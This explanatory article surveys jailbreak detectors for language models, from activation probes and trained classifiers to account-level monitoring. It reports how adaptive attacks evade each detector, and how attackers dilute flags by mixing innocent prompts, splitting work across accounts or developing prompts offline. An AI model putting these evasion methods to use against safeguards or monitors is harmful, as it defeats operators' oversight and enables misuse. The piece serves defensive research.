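A perplexity filter misses fluent jailbreaks because it doesn't assess what a prompt asks for. Some detectors examine the protected model's internal state while it processes the prompt, and others use a second model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. Both approaches catch many jailbreaks written in ordinary language, but both can also fail once attackers adapt. Researchers with full access to internal-state detectors beat most of them. Trained classifiers have done better, though mostly against people without access to their internals, and an automated attack has now beaten them too.

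### Measuring a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Requests that the model will refuse tend to produce different activations from harmless requests, and a detector can measure the difference.

HiddenDetect, one of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, starts from a direction in activation space associated with refusal words such as "sorry". It compares this direction, r, with the activations at the prompt's last token, h:

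similarity = (h · r) / (‖h‖ × ‖r‖)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. HiddenDetect combines the similarities from several layers and flags the prompt if the total is too high.

Predictable wording doesn't lower this score, so HiddenDetect can catch fluent attacks. Against PAIR, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on Llama 2 and 0.91 on Vicuna, but only 0.63 on Llama 3. Other detectors varied even more between models. HSF, a small classifier trained on last-layer activations, had an AUROC of 0.98 against the SAA attack on Vicuna but 0.002 on Llama 3, where it rated nearly every attack as safer than nearly every innocent prompt.

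### Attacks adapted to each detector

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of 200 ordinary prompts. They then gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, and changed GCG's objective to

(1 − λ) × L(comply) + λ × L(detect)

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to comply, the second falls as the detector rates the prompt less suspicious, and λ sets the balance between them. Jain and colleagues had used the same approach in 2023, with perplexity as the second term.

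The last two columns of the table give the share of attacks that both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection.

| Detector | What it examines | Detected, Llama 2 | Detected, Vicuna | Successful evasion, Llama 2 | Successful evasion, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | Whether activations stay in a region learned as safe | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
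| HSF | Activations in the last layer | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | Similarity of gradients to those of harmful prompts | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK (Zhang and colleagues' own) | Changes across all layers | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

The first four detectors caught between 38% and 83% of what appear to be ordinary GCG attacks, but none of the adapted attacks on Vicuna. Jain and colleagues' adaptive attack failed against perplexity filters, so these detectors may be even easier to evade with an optimised suffix than the 2023 perplexity filters were.

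Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that each detector monitors a small part of a very large space. An attacker can make that part look normal and still have plenty of freedom to change the rest. Carlini and Wagner had found a similar problem with detectors that used an image classifier's internal features.

MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) aims to remove that freedom. It keeps 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts for reference. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours at every layer, so its ranks should stay low. A jailbreak tends to be close to harmful prompts at some layers and move towards harmless ones at later layers. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of ranks.

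Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't calculate a gradient for them and has to optimise a substitute, such as the distance to the harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes on Llama 2, each with nine values of λ. MTK's detection rate averaged 85% over the 27 combinations.

But an attacker would use the best combination, which drew an undetected harmful answer 19% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Zhang and colleagues also designed both the detector and the attacks on it, and all the attacks were versions of GCG. A random search like the one in PRS doesn't need gradients, so the main obstacle MTK poses might not slow it down much.

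### Innocent prompts with alarming words

A detector that responds to meaning can flag an innocent prompt for mentioning crime or violence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. They tested detectors on such prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to measure excessive refusals, using the thresholds they had set on ordinary prompts.

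| Detector | GCG attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Innocent prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge the prompt, caught the most attacks but also flagged more than half of these innocent prompts with alarming words. An overall false-positive rate would barely show this problem. If 2% of innocent prompts contained such words, SelfDefend's overall rate would rise only from 4% to 5%, but those prompts would account for over a fifth of the false alarms.

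Zhang and colleagues say that most detectors do much worse on these prompts, but in their own figures only four of the seven competitors do. MTK also had an advantage, because 200 of its harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench. Similar examples cut SelfDefend's false-positive rate from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection. They helped HSF less, lowering its false-positive rate from 32% to 27% but also its detection rate from 38% to 23%.

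### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield uses a model's activations to score how closely a prompt resembles harmful requests and how closely it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high, so an attacker can evade it by lowering either one. The JBShield paper reports that adaptive attacks never succeeded in some settings.

Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked JBShield again in *Revisiting JBShield*, using Llama-3-8B and 100 harmful requests. When the suffix search aimed only to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, 6 attacks drew a harmful answer and escaped detection. When it aimed only to lower the harmfulness score, 47 did. Derya and Sunar present combining the two aims as the strongest attack, with a 53.4% success rate, but it also succeeded 47 times. The percentage is higher because they divide by the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix.

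JBShield can also change the model's activations to steer it towards refusing, which cut the combined attack's success rate to 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't reliably help. With 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, the attack's success rate against the detector alone ranged from 44% to 64%, with no clear trend.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, called RTV. It measures the similarity to a refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how far these numbers, f, are from those of a reference group:

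distance = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here μ is the group's average and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together. A deviation counts for more if the numbers rarely vary in that way. RTV flags prompts that are far from both harmless and openly harmful prompts. It leaves openly harmful prompts for the model to refuse.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, and at 1% it caught 81% of them. Derya and Sunar then adapted the attack to RTV with full knowledge of the detector. The best version succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Dividing steps by success rate gives about 100 times as much work per success as against JBShield.

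That would be a large improvement, but the adapted attack may have been faulty. The search minimises its objective, and the term meant to make a prompt look harmless is

weight / (squared distance from harmless prompts + a tiny constant)

Minimising this term increases the distance, the opposite of what the attacker wants. The formula may contain a misprint. But the smallest of the five weights worked best in a trial run, as one would expect if the term hindered the attack. Until someone repeats the test, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV is robust.

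An attacker may not need to adapt to evade RTV, which caught only 58% of 50 fluent prompts from PAIR. JBShield's rate was higher, at 77%, but it had the advantage of examples from each type of attack. All of these results come from one model.

Adaptive attacks have also defeated defences other than JBShield. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had mostly found attack success rates near zero.

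### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers assess the content of a conversation. Developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. The developers use these rules to generate many artificial examples, then train classifiers on them (*Constitutional Classifiers*). The 2025 version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

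According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs. In a public challenge, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works for most forbidden questions in a subject.

Later testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking text for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. A classifier that checks only the answer may miss the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt and can stop the answer partway through.

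To save computation, they put a linear probe in front of it. The probe multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(W · activations + b)

where W and b are learned and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. If the average is high, the system runs the exchange classifier and combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. This works better than either detector alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

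Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a break as serious if one strategy got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (first row = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
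| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest gain is in computation, which fell to about 1% of the amount needed to run the model. Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that fall didn't come from the new architecture.

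The final system had one serious break in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. That break took 30 hours to find, and nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a much better record than any perplexity filter's, but one break is too few for a precise comparison with the older versions. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

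Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks that specialists can find. The volunteers found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues presented what they believe is the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). The attacker needs no inside access.

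### Blocking more to be safer

Anthropic has since accepted many more false alarms on its most capable models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it set the safeguards to trigger in up to 5% of sessions, including some with only harmless requests. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above. The launch version blocked almost all biology questions.

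Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". The classifier blocks requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through, much as a perplexity filter does with a lower threshold. Developers can shrink the margin by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which they can't do with a perplexity filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this to allow more harmless uses, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests.

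Blocked users also get an answer from a less capable model, so they lose less than they would from a refusal. Professional biologists still lose access to the stronger model for subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon.

Retraining also helps against known attacks. After someone reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique over 99% of the time. As with retrained spam filters, this result doesn't show how well the classifier would block the attacker's next technique.

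### What an attacker has to give up

Passing a surface filter can cost an optimised suffix very little of its success, and it costs a fluent jailbreak nothing.

A content classifier should be harder to evade than a detector based on surface statistics, because the attacker has to hide the request's purpose from the classifier while keeping it understandable to the protected model. Disguising the request can also make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who needs expert help may gain little from such a weakened model.

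However, an attack can evade a detector without greatly reducing the model's capability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Davies and colleagues' attack evaded the latest deployed classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, while the three Claude models tested lost less than 5% of their capability.

An attacker who can see a model's internal states needs little effort to evade a detector that reads them, as the results on Vicuna show. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Zhang and colleagues manipulated them, as did Derya and Sunar, but both teams had the model's weights. An outsider can compute a prompt's perplexity independently but can't compute a closed model's activations, so they have to send the prompt to the company to find out whether it passes the probe.

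This difference in access also makes it hard to tell which type of detector is stronger. Zhang and colleagues' attackers knew everything about the detectors they beat, while Anthropic's red-teamers saw only the system's responses. Nobody has published a test of the production probe against an attacker with full access, and the probe might do no better than HiddenDetect did.

### A surface check in front of a costlier detector

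A perplexity filter is a poor first stage if it passes only the prompts it flags to a detector that needs more compute. Like NVIDIA's length rule, it would fail to pass on too many attacks, including nearly all fluent jailbreaks.

A perplexity filter can also require more computation than a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. GPT-2 Large, which NVIDIA's rules use to compute perplexity, needs roughly 1.5 billion, or about 4,000 times as many. Looking up word pairs or counting symbols takes very little computation, but a company that runs its own model can add a much more informative probe with almost no extra computation.

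The subject of a request is a better basis for first-stage screening than the predictability of its text. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen can easily write fluent prompts but will find it harder to keep biology out of them.

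A surface check is more useful as a second trigger for the more compute-intensive detector. In a hypothetical case, a probe normally detects 90% of attacks, but an attacker has found suffixes that reduce this to 10%. A perplexity filter flags 95% of those suffixes, independently of the probe.

| Attack | Sent on by the probe alone | Sent on by the perplexity filter alone | Sent on if either flags it |
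|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent jailbreaks | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Suffixes tuned against the probe | 10% | 95% | 95.5% |

The probe already sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so adding a perplexity filter that flagged another 0.1% would increase that stage's work by only about 2%.

A perplexity filter might stop attacks like Zhang and colleagues', which optimised suffixes to fool the model and the detector but didn't also require low perplexity. Nobody has tested how much that third requirement would lower the attacks' success rate. Gursoy and Mansard's attack on an image detector evaded three signals at once almost every time, so the filter's extra protection might not last long.

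## Adding up weak signals over many prompts from one account

Most of the detectors described so far evaluate each prompt or conversation separately, so an attacker's fifty failed attempts don't make the next one more suspicious. A chatbot company can instead keep a history for each account, much as email providers track each sender's reputation. A rule too weak to justify blocking a single prompt might then identify an attacker after a few dozen prompts.

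### The trail that a search leaves

Someone who searches for a jailbreak by trial and error sends many versions of the same request. A search like GCG changes a few tokens at a time, while a language model that rewrites the request keeps the request's aim and varies the framing. The prompt that finally works may look ordinary, but the earlier ones can be odd, nearly identical to each other, or both.

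Davies and colleagues needed about 660,000 queries to develop their automated jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers. They acknowledge that these queries trigger many flags, which would get the attacker banned from a range of real systems.

Searches for fluent jailbreaks can be much shorter. *PAIR*, an attack in which one language model rewrites requests sent to another, found jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Gemini in several dozen queries, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) allowed attackers only twelve calls to the model per question. Within that limit, PAIR got correct answers to 63% of their dangerous biology questions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 15% for asking directly. On GPT-5, PAIR got correct answers to only 13%.

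### Near-identical images

Researchers first tried this idea on image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier has to send it many slightly different versions of an image and watch how the label changes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector for this pattern in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It converts each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers, and stores them in the account's history. If a new image is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history, the operator bans the account. Chen and colleagues set the distance threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

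Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered 288 detections per altered image and the other 6,377. Both triggered one detection for every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues then disguised the queries by changing their brightness, rotating them or passing them through a neural network trained to make them look different without changing their label. With the best disguise, the attack succeeded 76% of the time but still triggered 97 detections, so the attacker would have needed about 97 accounts.

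Four years later the defence looked much weaker. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues beat it with 2 to 21 accounts in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), mostly because newer attacks needed fewer queries. The attacks that used only two or three accounts had an easier goal, because any wrong label counted as success. Attacks that had access only to the model's labels and had to produce a particular wrong one, as in the 2019 tests, needed 19 to 21.

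Feng and colleagues also attacked two defences that compare each image with queries from every account, so opening new accounts doesn't help. These defences reject similar queries, and the attacker can use the rejections to learn how different the next query must be. Six unmodified attacks never succeeded against one of the defences, Blacklight. After adaptation, at least one attack succeeded 99–100% of the time on each of three image collections. The extra queries would have cost from under $1 to about $18 per image. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

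A small test on text had a similar result. Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0%, but a preliminary adapted version of the attack raised it back to 78%. The attack only had to fool a text classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how often a jailbreak would still work after the same changes.

### Adding up flags

An operator can also count how often a weak rule flags an account. As a naive Bayes spam filter does with words, the operator adds a weight for each prompt, flagged or not, to the log odds that the account belongs to an attacker. NVIDIA reports that its length rule flags 31.19% of attack prompts and 7.44% of innocent ones. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only attack prompts, and the results for different prompts are independent.

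| Result for one prompt | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | ln(0.3119 / 0.0744) = +1.43 | Multiplies them by 4.2 |
| No flag | ln(0.6881 / 0.9256) = −0.30 | Multiplies them by 0.74 |

An attack prompt therefore adds, on average,

0.3119 × 1.43 − 0.6881 × 0.30 ≈ 0.24 nats

Raising the odds that an account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 1,000 to even takes ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (units of evidence measured with natural logarithms), so an attacker reaches even odds after about 28 prompts. An innocent prompt subtracts 0.17 nats on average, so most innocent users look more innocent over time.

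Individual accounts vary around these averages. With 28 prompts, an account needs nine flags to reach even odds of being an attacker. About 53% of attackers would get at least that many, but only one innocent user in 7,700 would. Among a million accounts, 1,000 of them attackers, the operator would identify 527 attackers and suspect about 130 innocent users, a precision of 80%. The same rule applied to single prompts had a precision of 0.4% when one prompt in 1,000 was an attack.

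### How attackers keep the total low

This result depends on attackers continuing to trigger the rule. If they lower their flag rate to 7.44%, the same as innocent users, each prompt subtracts 0.17 nats. After 28 prompts, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110,000. Any flag rate below about 17% lowers the odds, so attackers don't have to match innocent users exactly. With NVIDIA's rule, they could probably lower their flag rate enough by writing shorter prompts.

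Attackers can also mix in innocent prompts. If half the prompts are innocent, the average evidence falls to 0.04 nats per prompt, and it takes about 184 prompts to reach even odds that the account is an attacker's. With two innocent prompts for every attack, the accumulated evidence increasingly favours innocence.

The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues tested a defence against this kind of dilution. Their detector scores each prompt for harmfulness, keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, and has a language model judge them together. Innocent prompts can't push suspicious ones out of this list, although they would push them out of a list of the most recent prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in enough innocent prompts still raised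 the false-positive rate considerably.

*Magnet* (2026) describes a different kind of total, a record of which components of a known type of attack a user has obtained across all sessions, such as a login form in one and code for sending email in another. An innocent prompt can't remove a component from the record. But experts must list the components in advance, and the detector must interpret what the user received, which a surface statistic can't do.

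Pooling sessions can also hide an attack that is visible in a single session. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a language model caught 14 of 26 attacks when given each session separately and 13 when given the full log. With the full log, it missed six attacks that it had caught from single sessions.

An attacker who searches elsewhere for a working prompt leaves almost no evidence on the account. Perplexity filters are especially vulnerable to this because attackers can run their own copies. If the finished prompt works on the first try, the company sees only that prompt, and even a flag raises the odds of an attack to only about 1 in 240. Chen and colleagues noted that their detector couldn't catch attacks developed offline.

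### Spreading the work over accounts

Attackers who have to experiment on the real service can use several accounts. If they split 28 prompts evenly across seven accounts, each account reaches odds of only about 1 in 380. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that new accounts take effort to create, may require separate payment details, and can themselves look suspicious. Those obstacles probably won't deter an attacker who needs only seven accounts, though they may deter one who needs hundreds.

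*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) tests a way to detect attacks split across accounts. In the test attack, one model divides a hacking task into harmless-looking pieces and gives them to agents that aren't told the overall aim. The monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from all users. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

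With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of innocent conversations. A monitor that judged conversations separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. The improvement is modest, and a 1.47% false-positive rate means many refusals for a large service. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 2.4–3.1%.

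Six people with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months. Renaming files or using different vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups, so the researchers made the monitor check several related groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that nobody had split up, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt after switching accounts. This is good evidence that searching for a jailbreak produces related prompts that a monitor can detect on language models too. However, the monitor compares the meaning of requests, and the study doesn't show that perplexity or length would reveal the same pattern.

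### Honest users with a bad record

The worked example assumes that flags on an innocent account are independent of each other. In practice, someone whose prompts are flagged because they contain code or are written in Hungarian will probably send more like them, which may be flagged too. An AI agent may also resend the same long document at every step, so one document can produce dozens of flags.

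If 1% of innocent users wrote so much code that the rule flagged 31.19% of their prompts, it could not distinguish them from attackers. About 5,300 of these users per million accounts would reach nine flags in 28 prompts, and precision would fall from 80% to 9%. Collecting more prompts would make this worse, since almost all of these users would eventually be classed as attackers. Separate thresholds for code and for each language would help, but an attacker could then put a request inside code.

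Flagging similar prompts also causes false alarms, because honest people rephrase a request until they like the answer. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to distinguish attackers from these users. It looks for attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions, which is not the aim of most jailbreaks. The detector links each prompt to the most similar earlier one in the session and classifies the pattern of links, and it also checks each prompt on its own. It caught 91–100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. That rate would still affect many honest users, and the design doesn't cover attackers who work together across accounts.

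Keeping a history also reduces users' privacy, and how much depends on what the operator stores. Adding up flags requires only one number per account. Comparing prompts requires a stored representation of each one, and having a model read a user's most suspicious prompts requires the text of those prompts. Chen and colleagues stored encoded images for a limited time, partly to reduce the privacy risk. Monitoring across accounts intrudes further on privacy because it processes everyone's conversations to find a few attackers.

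### What AI companies do

AI companies already act against accounts as well as individual prompts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated usage policy violations as one reason for a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewing flagged activity in context because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It refers some cases to the police.

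Prolonged misuse gives this kind of monitoring more evidence to combine. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that creating a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with an AI system. It therefore designed its ChatGPT agent's safeguards to look for patterns of prolonged malicious use rather than try to block every potentially dangerous question. Both studies by Brown and colleagues cite a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts.

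Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 update gives 1.45 million for the second half of that year, and the July 2026 update gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals don't measure how well account monitoring catches jailbreaks, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported countries. They also aren't evidence that Anthropic uses perplexity.

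A wrongful ban does more harm than a wrongful refusal, because the user loses access to the whole service. Both companies let banned users appeal, and Anthropic received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, about 5% of the number of bans. The share of wrongful bans could be higher or lower, since some innocent users don't appeal and some attackers do.

Even a company with perfect records of its own users may see only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. This is one reason OpenAI publishes its findings.
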